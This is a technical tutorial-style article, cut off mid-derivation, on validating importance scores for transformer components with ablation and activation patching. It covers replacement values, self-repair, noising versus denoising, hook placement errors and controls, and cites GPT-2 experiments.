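# Checking component importance scores in neural networks against causal interventions

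## What importance scores measure and what an intervention tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. A large network has too many parts to examine individually, so researchers usually start by ranking them. They give each part an importance score, which is meant to measure how much that part matters to some behaviour, and then look closely at the parts that score highest. Many of these scores take little compute because they involve no experiment on the network. A researcher might record how much a part's activity varies over a set of texts, or calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activity.

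Anyone with a copy of a neural network can also test a component's importance directly, by stopping the network partway through a run, overwriting the value the component has just computed, and letting the run continue to see how the output changes. Importance scores that take little compute agree with these tests in many cases but disagree in others, often because of how the score works. How far to trust a ranking based on such scores therefore depends on whether anyone has compared them with direct tests.

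### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an old model on which researchers have tried many of the methods below.

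The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is the residual stream. If $z^l$ stands for the residual stream after layer $l$, then

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m^l$ the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head fetches information from earlier positions in the text and writes it into the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time, and the intermediate values inside it are its neurons.

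After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Researchers often measure a behaviour by the difference between two logits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the obvious wrong one is "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time. A part of the network that raises the logits of all names equally leaves this difference unchanged, so the measure is useful for studying how the model chooses between names, rather than how it predicts that a name comes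 next.

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units to score, even though they are natural choices because the architecture supplies them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things and that heads have the same problem. One popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned direction is called a latent, and most latents are zero on any given input. The rewriting loses some information, so a latent's score applies to part of an approximate copy of the activations. When researchers put an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

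Here, a component is anything whose activation a researcher can read and replace, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron, a direction in the residual stream or a latent. In fine-grained work, researchers count the same neuron at two token positions as two components, because it may matter at one position but not at another.

### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, the older and cruder experiment, the researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one component's activation with an uninformative value, and measures the change in the output. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They suggested that this was because zero is arbitrary and later parts of the network may rely on a component's usual activation as a kind of constant. They instead used the component's average activation over a set of reference sentences.

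Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second, carefully chosen prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". To find the components that deal with the landmark, one picks a prompt that changes the landmark and as little else as possible, such as "The Louvre is in". The experiment then runs as follows:

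1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but on reaching the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the one saved from the Louvre run.
3. Let the rest of the computation proceed, and compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an undisturbed Colosseum run.
4. Do the same for every other component of interest.

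If the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" drops from 4 to 1 (invented numbers), the component carries much of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If it drops only to 3.9, the component carries little of that information, or another part of the network also supplies it.

In symbols, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of patching a component $n$ as

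$$I(n) = L\big(M(x;\, n \leftarrow n(x'))\big) - L\big(M(x)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ is the prompt on which the behaviour occurs (the Colosseum), $x'$ is the prompt that supplies the replacement (the Louvre), $n(x')$ is the component's activation on that second prompt, and $L$ is the researcher's chosen measure of the output. The arrow means that the experimenter sets the value directly, overriding the model's normal computation of it. To score a behaviour rather than a single sentence, Kramár and colleagues average the effect over many prompt pairs and take the absolute value.

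Ablation removes more information than patching does. While the model processes the Colosseum prompt, its activations reflect that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component removes whichever of these it carried, so a large effect shows that the component mattered but not what it mattered for. A patch from the Louvre prompt changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence type the same. A patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead change the language, and would pick out components that track it.

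### Total effect and direct effect

A change to one component affects the output directly, along the residual stream to the unembedding, and indirectly, by altering the inputs and therefore the outputs of later heads and MLPs. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines two quantities to separate these effects. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter holds all other components at their values from the undisturbed run, leaving only the direct path.

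Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a component's direct contribution to a logit can be computed without rerunning the model. The contribution is the component's output multiplied by the unembedding matrix, with the final normalisation scale held at its original value. Apart from the sign, it equals the direct effect of zero ablation.

A score that measures only direct effects can also miss a component entirely. Some of the heads that Wang and colleagues found act at the second "John" in the sentence, where they detect that the name is repeated. The model predicts "Mary" later, at the final "to". Only a component at that last position can write directly to the prediction, so the direct effect of these earlier heads is zero by construction. The model's choice of name still depends on them, because later heads use their output.

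Ablating a layer can also do less damage than its direct effect suggests, even though the ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may break later parts that depended on it. McGrath and colleagues found this for most prompts and layers when they tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on factual recall. Later layers changed their outputs in ways that compensated for the loss, and in the middle of the network this self-repair restored roughly 70% of it. A layer therefore has at least two correct measures of importance on the same prompt, and they can differ widely.

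### Four families of score

Importance scores fall into four broad families. Activation scores measure how large a component's activation is over a set of inputs, how much it varies, or how often it is nonzero. Gradient scores use the slope of the output with respect to the activation to estimate the effect of a larger change. Shapley-style scores, which come from game theory, average a component's marginal contribution over the possible orders of adding components to the network. Intervention scores are the measured effects of ablation or patching.

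A score is a proxy when a researcher computes it without carrying out the intervention whose effect it is supposed to indicate. Whether a score is a proxy therefore depends on what it is used for. The unembedding calculation above, for example, gives the direct effect of a zero ablation exactly but is only a proxy, sometimes a poor one, for the total effect. The ablation or patching experiment that checks a proxy is the reference intervention. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both. It ranks attention heads by a contrast in how strongly each one writes toward one answer token over another, then tests selected heads by setting their outputs to zero or replacing them with averages from contrasting prompts.

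### Why researchers use proxies at all

For small models and coarse components, it is better to test every component directly than to rely on proxies. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a prompt pair takes only 144 runs. Kramár and colleagues, who developed a fast approximation to patching, grant that their method brings no benefit to the common practice of patching large components on short prompts.

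Testing every component becomes impractical with finer components and bigger models, because each intervention needs its own forward pass (one complete run of the model from input to output). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, still gives this as the method's main drawback. Kramár and colleagues estimate the time required for Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neuron components, or about 2.6 million neurons at each position. At a thousand forward passes a second, which would be very fast for a model of that size, testing them all would take a month. This would measure the effects for only one prompt pair, and a claim about a behaviour needs many pairs. Sparse autoencoder latents raise the same difficulty, and Sharkey and colleagues expect patching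 each one to require a prohibitive amount of compute in large models.

Attribution patching, the best-known gradient proxy, estimates the effect of every component on a prompt pair using two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. This replaces billions of runs with the equivalent of a handful, but the results are estimates, and their errors may not be random.

In practice, researchers compute importance scores first and then test them with interventions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a gradient method to look for the parts of a model that govern choices between sooner and later outcomes. The method pointed to a wide band of layers, 21 to 35. Exact patching on 71 prompt pairs then narrowed most of the effect to four components, two attention layers and two MLPs. The attention part of layer 24, which the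 gradient method had also flagged, had the strongest effect. The gradient method found the right region, but patching was needed to settle the details.

### A small invented network

The ways in which scores go wrong are easier to see in a network small enough to check by hand. The following one is made up. It has five components, A to E, and a single output F:

$$F = 0.01A + 3B + 2\max(C, D) + 4\min(E, 1)$$

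On the prompt of interest, the activations are A = 10, B = 1, C = 1, D = 0.9 and E = 3. Every component has a reference value of 0, so ablating a component has the same effect as patching it from the reference prompt. The four terms contribute 0.1, 3, 2 and 4, so F = 9.1.

Each component stands for a situation that occurs in real networks. A is very active, but the rest of the network barely uses it. B is modest in size, but the output depends on it heavily. C and D are duplicates, since the network uses only the larger of the two. E feeds a part that saturates, so values above 1 make no further difference.

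| Component | Activation | Fall in F when ablated alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 4 |

Ranking by activation size puts A first, then E, with B and C tied behind them. Ranking by variance gives the same order if, for example, each component takes its listed value on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest. Ranking by the effect of ablation puts E first and B second, and ablating A has almost no effect. The activation score correctly identifies A as the most active component in the network, but it does not account for the 0.01 that multiplies A later on. Real models also have directions like A, which is why *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) treats importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity.

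For C and D, it is the intervention that misleads. Ablating both lowers F by 2, more than a fifth of the total, but testing one component at a time suggests that the pair contributes almost nothing. When only C is ablated, D takes over at 0.9, so F falls by only 0.2. Ablating only D has no effect. As a result, the five single effects in the table sum to 7.3, while removing everything lowers F by 9.1. The difference of 1.8 is the contribution that either C or D can make when the other is ablated.

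Wang and colleagues found this problem in GPT-2 small. They knocked out all the heads they had identified as copying the correct name into the output, expecting the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead, including several that did not normally do so. This makes the real case worse than the invented one, where D is visibly active before anyone removes C.

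The single ablations correctly gave zero for D, because removing D alone does not change F. Zero would be the wrong answer if the question were whether the network uses D at all. A researcher who has not decided whether to measure the effect of removing D alone or to find out whether the network uses D can draw a false conclusion from a correct measurement.

Now suppose that F is the strength of some harmful tendency, and that a developer has time to study two components and plans to disable them. If the developer chooses by activation, they pick A and E. Disabling E works, but disabling A lowers F by only 0.1, and B, which accounts for 3, stays in place because nobody studied it. If the developer chooses by single ablations, they pick E and B and do much better, but they may well report, wrongly, that C and D are harmless. An argument that the system is safe to release would repeat this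 mistake if it relied on that report.

Kramár and colleagues consider missing an important component a more serious mistake than overrating an unimportant one, and the example shows why. The first ablation reveals how little the overrated A does, and it takes only one forward pass. B ranks below the point where testing stopped, so the only sure way to discover that it belongs higher is to test the components that the ranking was supposed to let researchers safely skip.

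## State the claim and choose the intervention that tests it

Whether component D in the invented network is important depends on what "important" means, and this is often unclear in claims about real networks too. No experiment can confirm or refute such a claim until the person making it specifies the behaviour and how to measure it, the inputs, the value that replaces the component's activation, whether the test damages a working run or repairs a damaged one, and whether the claim concerns the total or the direct effect.

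### Five choices in one formula

A slightly more general version of the patching formula has a place for each choice:

$$I(n) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(M(b;\, n \leftarrow r)\big) - L\big(M(b)\big)\Big]$$

As before, $M$ is the model, $n$ the component and $L$ the measure of the output. The base prompt $b$ is the one the model is processing when the experimenter intervenes. The replacement value is $r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of base prompts.

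$L$ specifies the behaviour, $\mathcal{D}$ specifies the inputs, and $r$ defines what "without the component" means. The experiment tests for damage if the model normally succeeds on $b$, and for repair if $b$ is a corrupted prompt on which the model fails. The formula as written gives the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter also holds the later components fixed.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a shortcut for calculating the direct effect in a repair experiment. Just before the final normalisation, the shortcut subtracts the component's damaged-run output from the residual stream and adds its working-run output. The indirect effect is the total effect minus this direct effect.

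### What to put in the component's place

Researchers mostly use five replacement values, and each one answers a different question.

| Replacement | What it removes | How far it pushes the model from normal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes, including any constant part | Far, if the usual output is far from zero | What would happen if someone cut this component out? |
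| Mean over a reference set | Whatever varies within that set | Usually less far, though the average may be a value that never occurs | Does the model use this component to tell these inputs apart? |
| Resampled: the activation on a random other input | Information about this input, with information about another in its place | The value is normal but conflicts with the rest of the run | Does the output depend on this component matching the input? |
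| Counterfactual: the activation on an edited version of the input | Only what the edit changed | Least far, if the edit is small | Does this component carry the edited property? |
| Optimal: the constant that does the least damage | Information about this input | As little disruption of the output as a constant allows | How well could the model do without this component's information? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the gap between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into a reference mean and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The study still used zero ablation because the practical versions of mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads. It therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads' total output.

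How much the choice of replacement value matters depends partly on where a component's activations normally lie. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most neurons in attention layers have activations clustered symmetrically around zero, so zero and the mean are nearly the same. A minority do not, and some have two separate peaks, so their mean may be a value they seldom take. When they replaced a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with each neuron's most common value, 50% with its mean and 48% with zero. With activations from random inputs, it fell to between 18% and 27%. In another model, RoBERTa, however, zero preserved the most accuracy once they had replaced 90% of the neurons.

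### Deletion, spoofing and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself, which may lead later components to treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the model's other activations and produce activations that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needs the component's information.

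Component E in the invented network shows the difference. As before, E is 3 on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest. It contributes $4\min(E, 1)$ to F, which is 4 when E is 3 and 0 when E is 0.

| Replacement for E | Value | Fall in F on the prompt of interest | Squared change in F, averaged over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Resampled | 3 or 0, equally often | 2 on average | 8 |
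| Optimal | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

Zero ablation makes every prompt look like one on which the switch is off. Mean ablation makes every prompt look like one on which the switch is on, because the mean is above the point where E saturates. As a result, E is the most important of the five components under zero ablation but has no effect under mean ablation, where B ranks first. A value of 0.5 corresponds to neither switch position and does half as much damage over all prompts as the first three replacements, whose extra damage is spoofing.

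Optimal ablation searches for this least harmful value. In symbols, it is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell\big(M(x;\, n \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original output. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. They also prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. The reason is simple: a random replacement does the average of the damage that its possible values do, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

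On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, most of the measured effect of zero, resampling and mean ablation was harm from the inserted value. For the median head or MLP, the effect of optimal ablation was only 11% of the zero-ablation effect, 18% of the resampling effect and 33% of the mean-ablation effect, but 89% of the counterfactual effect.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation can leave some spoofing, because a component that always carries precise information may have no neutral value. The optimised constant might also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. And because each component needs its own trained constant, a sweep over millions of neurons takes a lot of compute.

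Counterfactual ablation needs no training, but someone has to write the edited prompts. As in the Colosseum and Louvre example, the experiment finds only components that track what the edit changed. For broad behaviours, a suitable edit may not exist.

### How often the ranking changes

The choice of ablation can change which component ranks as most important. In one 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the activation of an SAE latent for repeated words by 57%, while zeroing head 2 did almost nothing. With mean ablation, head 2 had the largest effect, raising the activation by 14%, and ablating head 3 also raised it slightly. A researcher who had run only the zero ablation would have named head 3 as the latent's source. The experiment covered one layer of one model, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

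Li and Janson ranked all the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by importance on the name task, using several ablation methods. They compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resampled ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. This is good evidence against using zero ablation in place of a counterfactual test, at least on this task. It is weaker evidence that optimal ablation gives the right order, because counterfactual ablation is itself an imperfect standard.

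Some findings hold when the replacement method changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed whole circuits in five models, then repeated the work with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. They also subtracted the loss of accuracy from ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, which probably cancels some of the general disruption. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tried eight replacement methods on its selected heads. Even the least effective method removed between 52% and 81% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols in the prompt. The heads therefore mattered under every method, but the least effective method fell below the study's 85% threshold for every symbol order.

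*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a similar result. It took ten selected heads on each of nine tasks and counted how many of these 90 selections were among the 100 heads with the largest measured effects. In one comparison the count was 31 under mean ablation and 32 under counterfactual patching, and in another it was 46 and 39. Findings about whether a set of heads matters seem more robust than findings about how much each head matters or which matters most.

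### Missing content and wrong content

Li and Janson treat spoofing as an error to minimise, but Guo, Du and Chen (2026) use it as evidence in *Beyond Importance*. They argue that if replacing a component's content with content from the wrong prompt disturbs the answer more than removing its content does, the component must be carrying content that later layers use.

Their method compares two interventions on the same component. They split GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one for the attention part and one for the MLP of each layer, and intervened on what each group writes at the last token of the prompt. In the swap, they inserted the group's output from a donor prompt, which they picked from the ten prompts most similar in how strongly the model preferred the right answer and in how much each layer contributed. In the other intervention, they inserted zero. If $Y$ is the logit difference between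 the right answer and a wrong one, the two scores and their contrast are

$$S_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{zero}}$$

These are versions of Sobol indices, which statisticians use to measure how much of the variation in an output depends on each input. A positive $\delta$ means wrong content changes the answer more than missing content does. Because of the squares, a swap that improves the answer counts as much as one that worsens it.

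On 500 matched pairs of factual prompts, the first layer's MLP had the highest swap score of the 24 groups. It ranked 9th by zero ablation, 11th by the unembedding calculation and 13th by a refined form of attribution patching. Its swap score was 2.31 times its zero score, and $\delta$ was 0.103. In one case, the model was completing "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and the donor prompt was "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The swap moved the right answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th.

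A further experiment tested what information the MLP carries. When the donor prompt differed in both its subject and the relation it asked about, the swap score was 0.214. Using a donor with the same subject lowered the score only to 0.172, but using one with the same relation lowered it to 0.081. General disruption would not explain this pattern, so the damage seems to depend on the content swapped in. That content may be quite simple, however, because the first MLP receives little information beyond the last word of the prompt, and prompts about the same relation tend to end in similar words.

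That would also fit the results on name completion, where the prompts end in the same word. On that task, $\delta$ was negative for the first MLP and most positive for attention layers 9 and 10. Guo and colleagues therefore describe carrying content as a role a component has in a given task, not as a fixed property of the component.

Two of their checks strengthen the factual result. Replacing zero with the mean left $\delta$ positive, at 0.067. Holding the later attention and MLP outputs at their undisturbed values during the swap removed 82% of its effect, so a measure of direct effects would have missed most of the MLP's influence. The experiments cover only single-token answers and interventions at the last position.

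The extra damage from a swap is an error if the claim is that the model needs a component's information, because it inflates the component's importance score. If the claim is instead that later layers act on whatever the component supplies, that damage is the effect to measure. Someone planning to change a model's answers by editing the component would want to measure this effect.

### Breaking a working run or repairing a broken one

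Most of the experiments so far put an outside value into a working run. Researchers call this noising when the value comes from a corrupted prompt. In denoising, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the experimenter restores one component's activation from the clean prompt. Noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

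Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests can give opposite results. Let components P and Q both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the output before and after intervening on P alone.

| Output of the circuit | Noising P | Denoising P |
|---|---|---|
| P AND Q | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| P OR Q | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

P and Q are each necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate. Noising therefore finds both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. In a transformer, a head that relies on an earlier head's output forms something like an AND gate with it. A head and its backup form something like an OR gate, which is one source of self-repair.

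Denoising also shows that D can have a large effect on F, even though D scored zero in the ablation test. If every component in the invented network starts at its reference value of 0, restoring D alone raises F from 0 to 1.8.

A component that is "sufficient" in this sense may still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron repairs the behaviour because its saved activation already includes the effect of the head. Denoising therefore finds the neuron but misses the head, while noising finds both.

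In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this asymmetry to classify connections. They add a third gate, the ADDER, whose inputs each contribute separately, so both tests detect them. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. This classification works only if both tests are equally strict, since a mismatch can make ADDER connections look like AND or OR connections. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for one function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the model needed together.

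*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme. Noising is still the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers. Running only the default risks missing redundant components.

### Choosing the metric and the corrupted prompt

Much current advice on these choices goes back to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). Zhang and Nanda repeated well-known denoising experiments with different settings and compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

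When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, adding noise produced a clear peak in importance around the MLP in layer 16, but the peak almost vanished with swapped words. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. But on some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave sharper results.

On the name-completion task, Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanism as well as removing information. The heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention, but under noise they split it almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads that steer this attention brought back the whole logit difference after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words wherever possible.

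The choice of which word to swap also matters. Corrupting only the repeated name missed most of the three main copying heads, while corrupting the first mention of each name revealed all three with almost every technique.

They recommended measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer, because probability can miss components that work against that answer. After the word swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected. Head 11.10, which was known to be harmful, lowered it by 0.022 and was missed, although the logit difference detected it. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither of the two known harmful heads was detected.

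Later researchers have largely kept this advice but qualified it. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it can rise even when a patch hasn't restored the right answer. A corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that simply breaks the model lowers that answer's logit and increases the difference. They suggest checking each answer's logit separately and computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run.

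Studies of tasks with more than two possible answers have changed the metric in other ways. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of nine alternatives from the logit of the original answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports differences in probability, because raw logits can mislead when the total probability of the candidate answers varies greatly between prompts. When many answers are correct, such as any later year, it subtracts the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. Chen and colleagues use both accuracy and KL divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution of predictions has moved.

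For prompts that have no natural partner, Li and Janson propose corrupting the subject by replacing its word vectors with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring five attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 43% of the lost probability, compared with 20% under noise. Recovery in layers 15 to 23, which seem to do little for the task, averaged 1.7%, compared with 7% under noise. The constant separated the layers more clearly, but that alone does not prove that it is more accurate.

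### Writing the claim down

A testable claim can take this form: "In [model], on [inputs], replacing [component] at [token position] with [value] during a [working or damaged] run changes [metric] by [amount and spread], while later components [recompute or stay fixed]." With invented numbers, the claim for the landmark example might be: "In GPT-2 small, on 200 prompts that ask which city a landmark is in, replacing the output of head 9.8 at the last token of a working run with its output on the same prompt about another landmark lowers the logit difference (right city minus the other landmark's city) from 4 to 1 on average (standard deviation of the drop: 0.5), while later components recompute."

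## Check that the intervention itself can be trusted

When a proxy score disagrees with an ablation, either one may be wrong. Even a fully specified claim, like the one about head 9.8 above, can rest on code that overwrites the wrong numbers or a metric that cannot detect the damage. Later layers may also hide what the component was doing. Most of the known faults are easy to check for.

### Hooks in the wrong place

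Experimenters usually intervene through a hook, a small function that runs when the model reaches a chosen point and can overwrite the values there. In GPT-2 small, an attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one vector of 768. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix called the output projection, which mixes the heads' outputs. To ablate one head, the hook must zero that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication. After it, each number can contain a contribution from every head, so zeroing 64 of them would remove part of all 12 heads' contributions and leave the rest of the target head's in place.

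A hypothetical example with two heads shows the error. The heads output 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Correctly ablating the first head means zeroing its output before the projection, which gives 1 and −1. Zeroing the first number after the projection gives 0 and 2 instead. The code raises no exception either way, because the vector has the same length before and after the projection.

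Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake, a misplaced hook, in an existing codebase and measured its effect on the results. In the test task, the model reads four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured with the misplaced hook correlated at only 0.057 with those measured with the correct one. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. In both models, the two top-five lists had no head in common. A proxy that perfectly predicted the effects of the correct ablation would therefore have seemed to fail when checked against the faulty one.

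Huang's code now includes tests to confirm that the hook zeroes only the requested head's values and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, also patches heads after their outputs are joined but before they are projected.

### Metrics with no room to move

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% of a set of small addition problems. No ablation can lower a score of zero. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can remove much of the model's confidence without changing its first choice, which leaves accuracy the same.

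The log-probability of the right answer avoids both problems. It averaged −0.83 on copying (a probability of about 0.44) and −7.44 on addition (about 0.0006), and both values can still rise or fall. Plain probability can't fall below zero, and Zhang and Nanda missed harmful heads because of that floor.

### Top heads need something to beat

The five largest of 144 effects will look large on the data used to select them, even if some were selected by chance. Huang therefore used half of the 200 copying examples to choose five heads and the other half to test them. Four of the five were in the first two layers (heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10 and 1.3), and the fifth, head 11.0, was in the last layer.

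On the held-out half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the right word's probability by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, which averaged 0.051. No set in either group reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

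The evidence was weaker that the five heads mattered for copying in particular. Ablating them hurt copying more than addition by 0.139, but 7.8% of random sets showed a gap at least that large. In a single rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the gap shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The heads still beat both sets of controls on copying. They therefore matter when GPT-2 small copies, but there is no good evidence that they are specific to copying, and an ablation in the first two layers may simply disturb all later computation. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed the same specificity test easily, with a gap of 0.492.

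Huang used only zero ablation and one way of splitting the data, so some of the 0.412 may be harm from the inserted zeros. The controls make this less worrying because the other heads were zeroed too.

### Self-repair can hide an important component

Matched controls guard against overstating a component's importance, but an ablation can also understate it when other components compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect. In one of their examples from Chinchilla 7B, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more to the model's preferred answer. Late MLPs also compensated by lowering that answer's logit less than they normally do. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn self-repair because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout.

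Across the 1,209 factual prompts that McGrath and colleagues used, direct effects correlated poorly with ablation effects except in the late layers. Large direct effects are most misleading about ablation results in the middle layers, where self-repair restores most of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance, with larger direct effects followed by more compensation.

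Early layers show the opposite pattern, with large ablation effects and almost no direct effect, because they influence the output through later layers. This disagreement between the two measurements doesn't mean either is faulty.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single heads on ordinary text, using several families of models. They measured

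$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where the first term is the change in the right token's logit after ablation and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it costs only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but no fixed correction factor would recover their true effects because the amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, such as head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation.

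Rushing and Nanda think that searches for important components mostly still work despite this, because a few components matter far more than the rest and a large effect is still large after it is halved. Components near the cut-off may end up on the wrong side of it. The argument also gives little support for using a small ablation effect to show that a component is harmless.

### Some of the repair comes from rescaling

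Part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found involves no other component at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scale factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that pushes in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except this step,

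$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

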